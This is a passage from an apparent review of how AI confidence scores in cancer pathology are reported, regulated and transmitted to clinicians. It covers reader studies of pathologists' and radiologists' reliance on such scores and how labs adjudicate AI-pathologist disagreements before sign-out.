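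They can also use the same chip to look for missing or extra pieces of chromosome. The classifier doesn't use these findings, so they can support or contradict its score. The table shows how Capper and colleagues would word the diagnosis in five difficult situations. "IDH wt" means the tumour has no IDH mutation, and "NEC" (not elsewhere classified) means the test results don't fit an established diagnosis.

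| Situation | Diagnosis in the report |
|---|---|
| Few tumour cells. Glioblastoma has the highest score, though below 0.9, and the chromosome changes support it. | "infiltration zone of glioblastoma, IDH wt" |
| The tumour looks slow-growing and the classifier gives glioblastoma, but the typical chromosome changes are missing. | "diffuse glioma with molecular features of glioblastoma" |
| Many tumour cells, but a score of only 0.5–0.8 for a low-grade tumour and no complex chromosome changes. | Low-grade glioma, NEC |
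| The tumour looks like glioblastoma, the classifier gives PXA, and there is no BRAF mutation. | "malignant glioma, histologically glioblastoma, methylation profile (anaplastic) PXA, NEC" |
| A score of about 0.3 for glioblastoma and no chromosome changes. | Not diagnostic. The team may test for typical mutations or discuss another biopsy. |

None of these diagnoses contains a number. The fourth reports the disagreement by giving both the microscopic findings and the classifier's result, rather than stating that "the AI disagrees". An oncologist can discuss both possibilities with the pathologist. The classifier's website also produces a report, which lists every class with a score above 0.3. A laboratory could attach it, but how many do is undocumented.

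Among 224 of the needle samples, the classifier's result conflicted with the routine diagnosis in 24 (10.7%), indicating a more malignant tumour in 15 and a less malignant one in nine.

Other evidence often resolves a disagreement between the classifier and the pathologists, sometimes in the classifier's favour and sometimes not. One tumour in Heidelberg looked like a slow-growing astrocytoma, but the classifier and the chromosome changes both pointed to glioblastoma, and the pathologists made that their final diagnosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) requires the loss of particular arms of chromosomes 1 and 19 for a diagnosis of oligodendroglioma. In samples with few tumour cells, the classifier sometimes gives astrocytoma a higher score even though this loss is present. The pathologists then overrule the classifier and diagnose oligodendroglioma.

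A high score also does not prove the sample was sound. Capper and colleagues found contamination with another patient's DNA in about one case in 300, and the classifier often still worked on these samples. They compare the sex predicted from the DNA with the patient's recorded sex to catch mix-ups.

The precedent applies only partly to programs that read ordinary slides. The methylation classifier measures something the pathologist cannot see, so its disagreement adds new evidence about the tissue. A prostate program grades the same image as the pathologist, so if they disagree, the clinician learns only that the two readings differ.

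### Scores from bacteria and from cancers of unknown origin

Microbiologists use scores every day that few treating clinicians see. MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry identifies bacteria and yeasts by measuring the masses of their proteins and comparing the pattern with a library. On the widely used Bruker Biotyper, scores run from 0 to 3. A score of 2.00 or more is a high-confidence identification, 1.70–1.99 is a low-confence one, and anything lower is no identification. If the score is too low, the laboratory can repeat the test, use another method or report only the genus. The doctor normally receives the organism's name, such as "Escherichia coli", without the score. Leaving out the score works because the laboratory can usually resolve the doubt itself, and because doctors choose antibiotics by organism and sensitivity results. The score also isn't a probability, so it would mean little to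 them.

Tests for a cancer's tissue of origin do give the oncologist a number. Doctors order them when a cancer has spread and nobody can find where it began. CancerTYPE ID, for example, measures the activity of 92 genes, reports the most likely tumour type with a probability, and lists other types as ruled out. Unlike a confidence score on a prostate slide, this probability is part of the result the doctor ordered, as are ArteraAI's risk estimates.

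### Rules on what each reader must receive

Most of the rules concern what the laboratory and the pathologist need to know. In the United States, federal regulations known as CLIA govern laboratories, and the College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits many of them. ISO 15189 is the international standard for medical laboratories. The FDA regulates AI programs as devices, and the EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems. Britain's Royal College of Pathologists offers professional guidance, which is not legally binding.

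| Source of the rule | What the laboratory or pathologist needs | What the treating clinician needs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIA | Validation before the laboratory reports patient results | The result and any interpretation; methods and performance data on request |
| CAP guideline on image analysis of HER2 | A pathologist's visual check of the area analysed and of the result | A note in the report that image analysis produced the result |
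| ISO 15189 | An estimate of measurement uncertainty, where relevant | Information about that uncertainty on request |
| Royal College of Pathologists | A pathologist who interprets the information | The pathologist's overall assessment |
| FDA device labelling | Intended use, type of output and limitations | No separate notice |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions for interpreting the output, and the means to override it | No separate notice |

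None of these provisions requires a confidence score in the report sent to the treating clinician, and only the 2019 HER2 guideline calls for the report to mention the software. HER2 is a protein that helps determine the treatment of breast cancer. The guideline covers programs that measure how strongly a tumour stains for HER2, not every program that looks for cancer or suggests a grade.

CLIA requires a report to include the test performed, the result and, where applicable, its units or interpretation. If a pathologist uses an AI score to help reach a diagnosis, the diagnosis is the result, and the regulations do not list the score as a separate item. But clinicians can ask the laboratory which methods it uses and request information that could affect how they interpret a result. According to *How to validate AI algorithms in anatomic pathology*, from the College of American Pathologists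 (CAP), neither CLIA nor CAP sets the number of cases for a validation study or the acceptable error. The laboratory's medical director decides both.

CAP is still developing its wider advice. Newitt reports that CAP has revised its checklist section on digital pathology, partly to keep up with AI. CAP's AI committee also planned to submit a guide to a journal in 2026, which Albert says will cover AI from development to monitoring and reporting. Existing rules on layout would apply to an AI result too. According to LabCE's *CAP Requirements for Surgical Pathology Reports*, a synoptic report, the structured list used for cancers, must pair each required item with its answer, as in "Grade Group: 2", so an unlabelled "0.64" would not comply.

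ISO 15189 addresses measurement uncertainty, which is how much a measured value could vary, but it does not require a confidence score. If a laboratory scans one slide five times and gets scores from 0.62 to 0.66, the measurement varies little, but the program could still be wrong about the cancer. When a laboratory uses a threshold to turn a program's number into a result such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious", the standard requires it to estimate the uncertainty of that number using representative positive and negative samples. This would show how easily a borderline slide's result could change.

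In Britain, the Royal College of Pathologists' *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) and digital pathology*, published in 2023, supports the technology but says its use must be clinically led. Pathologists will still have to interpret the information and produce the overall assessment, so they are responsible for what the clinician receives. The statement does not settle whether the report should mention AI. Fletcher's *Pathologists’ guide to artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the Australasian college issued guidelines in January 2025 that include a checklist for AI tools. Deman and colleagues describe their approach to validation and quality assurance as risk-based.

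The FDA's rule for software that assists with digital pathology requires the label to name the intended users, describe the output and say that the program is an aid to a complete evaluation of the slide. "Label" here means the manufacturer's information for the people who use the device. A urologist who receives the report doesn't use the device, and so may never see a limitation that the pathologist can read in the manual.

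Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, enough information to interpret its output, including its accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output. If one hospital employs both the pathologist and the urologist, the hospital is the deployer for both, but the pathologist is the obvious choice to oversee a program that reads slides.

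Neither article applies to these programs yet. Both were due to apply to AI in regulated medical products in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The Act also contains a duty to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. That duty covers the uses listed in Annex III, whereas diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical product. The Act may therefore not require hospitals to notify every patient whose slide a program has read.

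### Getting a score into the health record intact

A laboratory that wants to report a score needs computer systems that can carry it. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, can store an AI result with the name and version of the program, the finding, a degree of certainty and the place on the image. It can also store a coloured map and record whether each value is a probability or the share of that spot that a structure occupies. Viewing software can use that distinction to avoid presenting "70% pattern 4" as 70% confidence.

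IHE, an organisation that works out how hospital systems should combine such standards, has a profile called AI Results that specifies how programs store their findings in DICOM and how viewers retrieve and display them. IHE wrote the profile for radiology, and it serves the person looking at the image. Treating clinicians more often open the health record, which uses other formats.

One of these is FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 that divides a report into separate coded items. A laboratory can send the Grade Group as one item and a confidence score as another, with a record of the program that produced the score and the pathologist who checked it. HL7's work on AI transparency adds a label for data that AI produced or helped to produce, and ways to describe the model and the human review. A clinician can see from the label that AI was involved, but not whether the score is calibrated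 or how to act on it.

Much of this disappears if the receiving system accepts only text. Suppose the laboratory sends these items for one core:

- Grade Group 2, confirmed by the pathologist
- program name and version 3.1
- score of 0.64 for Grade Group 2, linked to one area of the slide
- review status: second opinion obtained

The health record might show only "Grade Group 2. AI score 0.64." The urologist can no longer tell what the score refers to or that a second pathologist reviewed the case. If the manufacturer later finds a fault in version 3.1, the hospital cannot search the record for the affected patients.

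Pathologists already have trouble getting results from other tests as searchable data. In a discussion published by CAP TODAY (2024), Ross Simpson, who runs pathology informatics at a Minnesota hospital, complained that outside laboratories send results as PDFs that his database cannot search. Some contained figures used in staging breast cancer, which staff could mistype when copying them out. He asked one company to send the figures as separate data, and it said it could not.

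Alexis Carter, a molecular pathologist in Atlanta, also warned in the same discussion that health record systems can split up molecular results and display them in ways that clinicians misread. Displaying a score separately from its explanation would carry the same risk. In *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) likewise treat uncertainty and data exchange as connected problems, since a weakness at one stage can affect the next.

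When clinicians need a comment to understand a diagnosis, Simpson's department puts it in the same field as the diagnosis and does not allow other systems to separate the two. A laboratory could do the same with a confidence statement, and should then open the report in the clinician's system to check that the whole statement appears.

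## Whether confidence displays help the person reading the image

Pathologists usually see a confidence score on the screen beside the slide before it enters the health record. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes uncertainty estimates as a quality check that lets pathologists decide whether to trust a prediction. If this check works, readers should accept more of the program's answers when the score is high and catch more of its mistakes when the score is low. Experiments have often found that AI makes image readers more accurate, but they have rarely separated the effect of the score from that of the diagnosis displayed beside it. The experiment that came closest to doing so found no clear gain from adding a score.

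### Eight pathologists and 115 laryngeal biopsies

The most detailed evidence from pathology comes from an experiment by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues that tested the Paris program for laryngeal biopsies. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals, ranging from newly qualified doctors to head and neck specialists, each read 115 slides once with the program and once without. The researchers randomly chose which reading came first for each pathologist, left at least two weeks between the readings and renamed the slides.

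With the program on, the screen showed the predicted diagnosis, a confidence score, a label of "high" or "low" confidence, and a heatmap that the pathologist could switch on and off. The confidence score was the gap between the two top-ranked diagnoses, shown as a percentage. All participants had a video tutorial and a written guide beforehand.

The results differed sharply between slides with high and low scores. The table gives the mean weighted kappa, which counts a mistake more heavily the further apart the two diagnoses are on the scale from benign to carcinoma.

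| Program's confidence | Kappa without the program | Kappa with the program | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.018 |
| Low | 0.522 | 0.533 | 0.342 |

The program also helped pathologists find cancer. They missed invasive carcinoma in 35 of 312 assisted readings (39 slides, eight readers). Without the program, their sensitivity was 82.7%, or about 54 misses in 312 readings. The p-value of 0.029 for this improvement comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for a change in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. For high-grade dysplasia, the improvement mentioned in the abstract is over the program working alone. Pathologists' accuracy rose only from 78.8% unaided to 80.3% with the program, which could easily be chance.

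In 19 of the 35 misses, the program had also failed to recognise the carcinoma. These 19 misses came from six slides, all with low scores. Some had crushed tissue or had been cut at an angle, and one had a tumour growing beneath a normal surface. Eight pathologists read the six slides, giving 48 readings, so they must have overruled the program and found the cancer in the other 29.

It is harder to say how many of the 19 misses the program caused. By the paper's count, pathologists had recognised the carcinoma in five of these readings, on four slides, when they worked without the program. Some of those five may be ordinary variation, because readers also change their minds without AI. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists read the same mammograms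 twice, six weeks apart, and their agreement with their own earlier readings ranged from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.60.

Less experienced pathologists made the worst of these mistakes. A newly qualified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted the program's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or benign tissue despite the low score. Two specialists also missed carcinomas but called them high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous error for the patient. One of them did so after rejecting the program's answer of low-grade dysplasia. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that a tutorial and a written guide are not enough for inexperienced readers. That is reasonable, but the comparison is based on a handful of people and six slides.

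The paper concentrates on over-reliance, but under-reliance led to nearly as many missed cancers. In 15 of the missed cases, the program had correctly identified carcinoma, 12 times with a high score, but the pathologists called it high-grade dysplasia. (These 15 and the 19 above total 34, so the paper leaves one miss unexplained.) Shown both a percentage and a label, the pathologists accepted some wrong answers with low scores and rejected some right answers with high scores, but they also corrected every dysplasia that the program had wrongly called carcinoma, whatever its score.

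### Isolating the effect of the score

The pattern in the kappa table can appear even when nobody looks at the score, so it does not prove that the pathologists used the score, following the program when it was confident and ignoring it otherwise.

Suppose a pathologist working alone is right on 80% of high-confidence slides and 60% of low-confidence ones, while the program is right on 95% and 60%, respectively. She ignores the confidence score and takes the program's answer on every third slide. Even so, her accuracy improves only on high-confidence slides, where it rises to 85% (two thirds of 80 plus one third of 95). On low-confidence slides it stays at 60%.

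Bellahsen-Harrar's team compared the whole display with no display, so the gain could have come from the diagnosis, the heatmap, the percentage, the label or a combination. To find out what the score adds, researchers need a third reading in which the pathologists see the predicted diagnosis without the score.

A breast ultrasound experiment comes closer. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, recruited 28 clinicians in the United States. About 60% were radiologists, and the others included oncologists and breast surgeons. They classified images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour, with help from a program that was right 81% of the time. The help increased in stages, with ten images at each:

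1. No AI
2. The program's diagnosis
3. The diagnosis and a probability for each of the three classes
4. All of this and the location of the suspected tumour
5. All of this, with the location divided into areas of high and low confidence

Clinicians were more accurate with any version of the AI than without it. Adding the probabilities to the diagnosis changed accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points (p = 0.835). Adding the location lowered accuracy by 7.3 points compared with the diagnosis alone, and the most detailed version lowered it by 6.8 points. The p-values imply a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a true effect of the probabilities of up to five points in either direction.

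The clinicians' opinions changed more than their accuracy. When the program displayed probabilities, they rated its accuracy about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale. The most detailed version took them longer to use and was harder to understand. Mental demand did not change significantly at any stage, and stress rose significantly only when the program added the tumour's location.

The design has two problems. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences. The researchers also recorded the program's diagnosis as the clinician's own whenever the clinician rated their agreement with it above neutral. This ties the clinicians' measured accuracy to the program's and may hide small effects of the display.

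A second paper on the same experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), looks at high- and low-confidence predictions separately. A prediction counted as high-confidence if the program gave its top diagnosis a probability of at least 90%. Compared with predictions shown without a probability, low-confidence predictions reduced clinicians' trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19, both on a five-point scale, and took longer to read. High-confidence predictions had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time.

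According to the abstract, however, high scores greatly increased trust and caused over-reliance that made clinicians less accurate. The increase in trust could easily be due to chance (p = 0.169). The claim about accuracy depends on two estimated drops in the results, 1.5 points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675).

These two p-values appear to have been swapped. As printed, they imply that one estimate is more than 30 times as precise as the other, although the two estimates for trust are almost equally precise. Swapping them back gives both estimates a standard error of about 3.7 points. Accuracy would then have fallen significantly on the low-confidence images, which were probably harder anyway, and there would be no evidence that high scores did harm.

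The remaining effect on behaviour is modest. Low scores made clinicians slower and more doubtful. Designers would want this, but it improves diagnosis only if the doubt leads clinicians to replace wrong answers with right ones, and the experiment did not show that.

### When the program is wrong

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on five medical experts who had to classify blood cells. Of the nine survey questions, three showed a correct prediction with low uncertainty, three a wrong prediction with high uncertainty, and three a wrong prediction with low uncertainty. The experts saw the cell, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the program. They agreed with it in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions.

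The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. That may be true, but the experts' agreement with 12 of the 30 wrong predictions cannot show whether they used the scores, because half of the wrong predictions had scores indicating low uncertainty. If all 12 agreements were with those 15 predictions, the experts heeded every warning of high uncertainty. If six were with those and six with the other 15, the scores made no difference. The paper gives only the total, and it has no comparison group that saw the predictions without scores.

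The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the prediction uncertain. This generally increased their confidence in correct predictions and reduced it in wrong ones that already had high uncertainty. The results were mixed for the falsely reassuring predictions. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong answer, and each time the expert said this was because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image.

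Older work had already found that pathologists tend to follow a program's mistakes. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, published in 2020, tested a program that tells two kinds of liver cancer apart. The program was right on 84% of 80 test slides. Compared with working without it, pathologists' odds of choosing the correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high when the program was right and about a quarter as high when it was wrong. Both effects appeared at every level of experience, and the program did not significantly change the overall accuracy of the 11 pathologists as a group.

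*Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022) used an online survey on Gleason grading to test whether information about the AI changed how much people relied on it. Each participant graded under several conditions. CAP Today reports that participants decided faster with the AI than without it, but points out that the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not check that respondents were pathologists. The survey also tested general information about an algorithm, not a score that changes from slide to slide, so it provides little evidence about whether a low score on one biopsy would make a pathologist look again.

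The liver cancer experiment showed that readers follow a program's wrong answers. In the newer laryngeal biopsy and blood cell studies, readers were shown how uncertain the program was, and some still followed its wrong answers. We can't tell from either study how many more would have done so without the score.

### Agreement, trust and self-confidence

Studies of confidence displays often report several kinds of improvement, only some of which mean that patients get better diagnoses. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and note that researchers mostly measure understanding, trust and performance. A display can improve understanding and trust without improving performance.

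This happened in the largest of the experiments on showing confidence. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from moles on magnified photographs of the skin. The clinicians worked alone in the first phase and saw the program's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw its confidence and an explanation that named the suspicious features and outlined them on the image. Balanced accuracy below is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

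| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis, explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the program | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the program was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The program's diagnosis alone produced nearly all the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy rose a further 0.9 points in the last phase, but that could be chance (p = 0.34). Yet clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% between the second and third phases, and their trust in the program by about 18%. Agreement with wrong predictions also rose, though not significantly, and a laboratory would want to rule out a real increase before adopting such a display.

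Most of this was probably due to the explanations. To examine the displayed confidence by itself, Chanda and colleagues compared images on which the program was confident with images on which it was not. Clinicians' average trust in its predictions was 6.95 for the first group and 6.96 for the second. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the program was confident, at 7.82 against 7.69. But the gap was already 0.07 in the second phase, when they could not see the program's confidence, so only about 0.06 of the difference could be due to the display.

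In a Dutch study of lung scans, radiologists also became surer much more often than they changed their findings. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, had 20 radiologists and trainees assess seven CT scans each, first alone and then with AI. They changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of the 140 assessments. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed in 82, usually upward. All the participants saw the AI's confidence, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the rest of the output.

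Agreement between pathologists can mislead in a similar way. In the laryngeal biopsy experiment, the average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736 when they used the program. Their agreement with the reference diagnosis rose by less than half as much, from about 0.68 to 0.73. Eight people who have seen the same suggested answer will tend to agree with each other, whether or not it is right. Consistent grading has some value of its own, because a patient's treatment should not depend on who read the slide. But a laboratory that measured only agreement between pathologists would overestimate how much the program had improved its diagnoses.

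### Which display works best

Few experiments compare one display with another, and most change several things at once. Jungmann's study of mammograms is typical. Four radiologists assessed 200 lesions, about half of them malignant. After their second unaided reading, they saw a heatmap of each lesion, then the program's diagnosis and its certainty, and could change their answer each time. Average accuracy was 75.0% without AI, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% with the diagnosis and certainty added. The final figure amounts to five or six more correct answers per radiologist than without AI.

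All four said that the certainty affected how much they trusted a prediction, and that a certainty of 70–80% with a plausible heatmap would make them change their minds. But the published accuracy figures do not separate the effect of the certainty from that of the diagnosis. The diagnosis could account for the whole gain, as it did for nearly all of it among the dermatologists. The heatmap may have misled them, since 55% of the changes they made based on the heatmap alone were wrong, compared with 37% of those they made once they had everything.

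The comparisons that experiments do allow are these:

| Displays compared | Study | Accuracy or decisions | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with or without class probabilities | Rezaeian and colleagues | No clear difference in accuracy | Probabilities made the program seem less accurate |
| Diagnosis, with or without class probabilities and tumour location | Rezaeian and colleagues | Accuracy 7.3 points lower with the additions | More stress |
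| Heatmap, with or without diagnosis and certainty | Jungmann and colleagues | 77.8% with the additions, 75.3% without | Certainty affected trust, according to the radiologists |
| Diagnosis, with or without explanation and confidence | Chanda and colleagues | No clear difference in accuracy | More trust and self-confidence with the additions |
| Diagnosis and confidence, with or without nodule features | Ewals and colleagues | Radiologists changed their assessments about equally often | Trust fell in the group that saw the features |

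In an earlier large study of skin images, which Chanda and colleagues cite, participants mostly ignored the program's explanations. Across these studies, most of the benefit came from the plain diagnosis, and adding detail sometimes made things worse, so a laboratory has little reason to pay extra for a more elaborate display.

These studies do not settle whether a percentage is better than a "high" or "low" label. The laryngeal program displayed both, so we can't tell which one the pathologists looked at. A label can also suggest a much higher or lower probability than the actual one. In the Dutch lung study, the program's confidence in a malignant prediction was the probability that nodules with such a prediction were malignant. This was 38% for "high confidence" and 25% for "low confidence", so even a nodule called malignant with high confidence was more likely to be benign. For benign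 predictions, "low confidence" still meant a 94% probability of being benign. The radiologists saw these percentages beside an icon for high, medium or low confidence. With the icon alone, they could have mistaken a 38% chance of cancer for near certainty.

Pop-up alerts and prediction sets could also help in theory. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest an alert for low-confidence predictions because their less experienced readers had overlooked the label, but they did not test one. Readers would have to notice it among all the other alerts on the screen, and how often it appeared would depend on the cut-off. Prediction sets would avoid the percentage, but Olsson's team only compared their sets with specialists' opinions. That comparison does not show what a pathologist would do on reading "Grade Group 2 or 3", and she may already have known that the case was borderline.

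### Whether the reader needs independent knowledge

One possible explanation for these disappointing results is that a score helps only readers who have knowledge the program lacks. A low score means the program's answer may be wrong, but the reader still has to find the right one. If she finds the same slides difficult for the same reasons, she will be least able to do this when the score is low.

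The laryngeal biopsies fit this explanation quite well. Without any AI, the pathologists' kappa was 0.731 on the slides where the program would have been confident and 0.522 on the others. Tissue that has been crushed or cut at an angle is hard for anyone to interpret. The skin study is also consistent with it. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to take the magnified images, gained slightly more from the explanations and confidence (a correlation of 0.2). Accuracy fell most among those who rarely used the technique, who had been the most accurate group with the diagnosis alone. But experienced clinicians may differ from beginners in other ways, such as how willing they are to contradict a computer.

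Independent knowledge is also not enough. In those five readings of laryngeal carcinomas, the pathologists had found the cancer on their own but then missed it with the program's help. In the 12 readings where pathologists rejected a correct, high-confidence diagnosis of carcinoma, they made the opposite mistake and gave their own opinion too much weight.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; working paper revised November 2025) compared radiologists' judgements with those of an ideal reader who uses Bayes' rule to combine their own information with the AI's. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between what they had seen and what the AI had detected.

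A hypothetical example shows how the two errors work. A radiologist puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1 based on their own reading of a scan. The program's output is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it.

- If the program and the radiologist rely on unrelated signs, she should multiply the odds by 4, which gives 12 to 1, or 92%.
- If she gives the program too little weight and multiplies by only 2, she arrives at 6 to 1, or 86%.
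- If both of them are reacting to the same shadow, the program tells her little that is new. The right multiplier might be 1.2, which gives 3.6 to 1, or 78%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap and multiplies by 4 still gets 92% and is far too confident.

A calibrated score does not prevent either error. The radiologist can learn from it how often the program is right at that score, but to combine it correctly with her own opinion, she also needs to know how often the program is right on scans that look to her like this one. No program in these experiments displayed that. Agarwal's team conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually best to have either a radiologist or the AI decide each case alone, and rarely best to have a radiologist decide with AI assistance. Pathology laboratories can't simply copy this division of cases, because NICE, for one, does not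 accept a final decision without a pathologist's oversight.

Independent knowledge probably matters, but the evidence does not show that a score is useless without it. The experiments mostly asked one person for an immediate answer. The eight pathologists in the laryngeal study had to work without outside help, and no special stain separates dysplasia from carcinoma in that tissue. In a real laboratory, a pathologist who sees a low score can show the slide to a colleague, who may have the knowledge she lacks.

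A program and a pathologist might each be right on 60 of 100 low-confidence slides that have two possible diagnoses. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 36 slides, both be wrong on 16 and disagree on 48. Always following the program would not make her right more often. But 24 of her 40 mistakes are among the 48 disagreements, and a colleague who reviews those slides has a chance to correct them. If she and the program make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and only the low score could prompt her to ask for help.

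## Resolving disagreement between the AI and the pathologist before sign-out

A laboratory can correct a disputed diagnosis more easily before sign-out than afterwards, when a urologist may already have acted on it. *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, 2026), a guideline update from CAP and a second American pathology association, recommends that pathologists set up procedures for reviewing cases to detect disagreements, and do the reviews early enough to affect the patient's care. It also warns that reviews add work, can delay reports and may cause tension between colleagues.

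These recommendations cover case review in general. For a disagreement with an AI program, the procedure would be:

1. The pathologist diagnoses the case without the AI, using any extra stains or opinions she needs, and locks the diagnosis.
2. She opens the AI output.
3. She checks whether the two differ under the laboratory's written definition of discordance.
4. If they do, she orders a stain or asks a colleague to settle the question (adjudication).
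5. She signs out the report.
6. The laboratory logs the disagreement and its outcome.

Specialist pathologists at two English hospitals worked in much this way on 386 cases during the third phase of Articulate Pro, the study of Paige Prostate. Browning and colleagues call the hospitals site A and site B.

### Locking the first diagnosis

Unless the pathologist locks her diagnosis before seeing the program's output, nobody can tell later whether the program changed her mind. If she is leaning towards Grade Group 2 during a concurrent read, then sees the overlay and settles on 3, the record shows only that she and the program agreed.

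Concurrent reading has practical advantages. The last phase of Articulate Pro used a concurrent read and made adjudication optional. At site A, 24.1% of cases had immunohistochemistry, compared with 38.9% before the hospital had the program, and the share also fell at the other two hospitals. Reports at site A were ready about 30 hours sooner on average, but turnaround did not change significantly at the other two. A laboratory could start with a second read, learn how often and why its pathologists disagree with the program, and then decide whether to switch to concurrent reading. Browning and colleagues suggest this staged approach for validating a program locally.

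A locked diagnosis is still not quite what the pathologist would have written without AI. The protocol told pathologists to finish any extra work before locking, but one locked a case as benign without a stain while waiting for the AI result on a tiny focus. The final diagnosis was Grade Group 1 cancer. The case was therefore recorded as a missed cancer detected by the AI, even though the pathologist had already noticed the focus.

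Other pathologists may have become more cautious. At site A, pathologists diagnosed 9.2% of cases as ASAP (suspicious but not conclusive) in the second-read phase, compared with 6.0% at baseline and 3.9% in the concurrent phase. Browning's team suggest that pathologists may have overthought these cases to avoid being contradicted by the program, but the difference could also be due to chance.

### Deciding which differences count

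Articulate Pro had separate rules for disagreements about diagnosis and grade. A difference in diagnosis counted if the program's only flag in the case would, if correct, change the result from benign to ASAP or cancer. It also counted if the pathologist had diagnosed ASAP or cancer and the program flagged nothing. For grade, the pathologist compared the two highest Grade Groups only in tissue she was sure was cancer, and could ignore a high grade in an area she considered benign.

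Ignoring these areas saves a great deal of work but can leave important disagreements unreviewed. For example, the rule does not require a second look if a man has an obvious Grade Group 1 tumour in one core and the program marks pattern 4 in another core that the pathologist thinks is benign. If the program is right, surveillance may no longer suit him. A laboratory could prevent this by requiring a second look at any flag that would raise the grade of the whole case.

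The exemption for Grade Groups 4 and 5 was based only on immediate treatment. Browning and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could matter for prognosis, but they would have needed 5–10 years of follow-up to study that. The exemption spared the two hospitals 18 adjudications, nine at each. A laboratory whose oncologists treat the two groups differently should count a disagreement between them as discordant.

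In this study, the grade alone seldom determined a man's options, even when adjudication moved him across the line between Grade Groups 2 and 3, where surveillance usually stops being an option. Nine men crossed that line, five downwards and four upwards, and the local review boards judged that the change could have affected the options of only two. One of the other seven already had a positive bone scan. The pathologist often does not have all this information when she signs out, so any rule based on grade, even one that counts only differences across this line, will send some cases for adjudication that turn out not to matter.

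### Stain or colleague, blinded or not

Whether to order a stain or consult a colleague depends on what the disagreement is about. Immunohistochemistry can show whether a gland has lost the outer layer of cells that surrounds benign glands, which helps the pathologist decide whether a focus is cancer. The pathologist needs another opinion to decide whether a tumour is Gleason 3 + 4 or 4 + 3, because staining can't distinguish them.

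In Articulate Pro, the second pathologist knew both the AI's answer and the first pathologist's, as is usual when pathologists consult each other. Knowing these answers may bias the second pathologist towards one of them.

Evidence on how second readers treat an earlier reading they can see comes from mammography. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists in Strasbourg the mammograms of 220 women, already marked by either a program or another radiologist. The second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the program rather than a radiologist. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. The researchers told the second readers the source of the marks in half of the cases. The second readers corrected the first reader's errors in 19.1% of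 readings when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they did not.

This suggests that hiding the source of an opinion can make a second reader less critical of it. But scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct marks from the program, while they apparently dismissed none of the radiologists' correct marks.

A laboratory that wants a more independent second opinion can ask the colleague to write down her own grade before she sees the AI's and the first pathologist's. This takes longer, but it also lets the laboratory track how often its pathologists disagree with each other. If the second opinion doesn't settle the matter, the case can go to a third pathologist. In *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022) did this with every breast biopsy on which two pathologists disagreed. Six cases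 still had no majority, so the pathologists had to review the slides together at a shared microscope. If doubt remains after that, the laboratory has to decide how to word it for the treating clinician.

### What adjudication changed, and what it cost

The protocol required adjudication in 91 of 250 cases at site A and 51 of 136 at site B, more than a third at each. Pathologists chose to adjudicate another 16 cases. Adjudication changed 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%), or about one in eight adjudicated cases. Five of the changes might have affected patient management (1.3% of all reports, or about one in 32 adjudicated cases).

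Of the 21 changes, 19 were to the grade. The table shows six of these, with all figures as Grade Groups.

| Pathologist | Program | Second opinion | Final report | Possible effect on management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Surveillance became an option |
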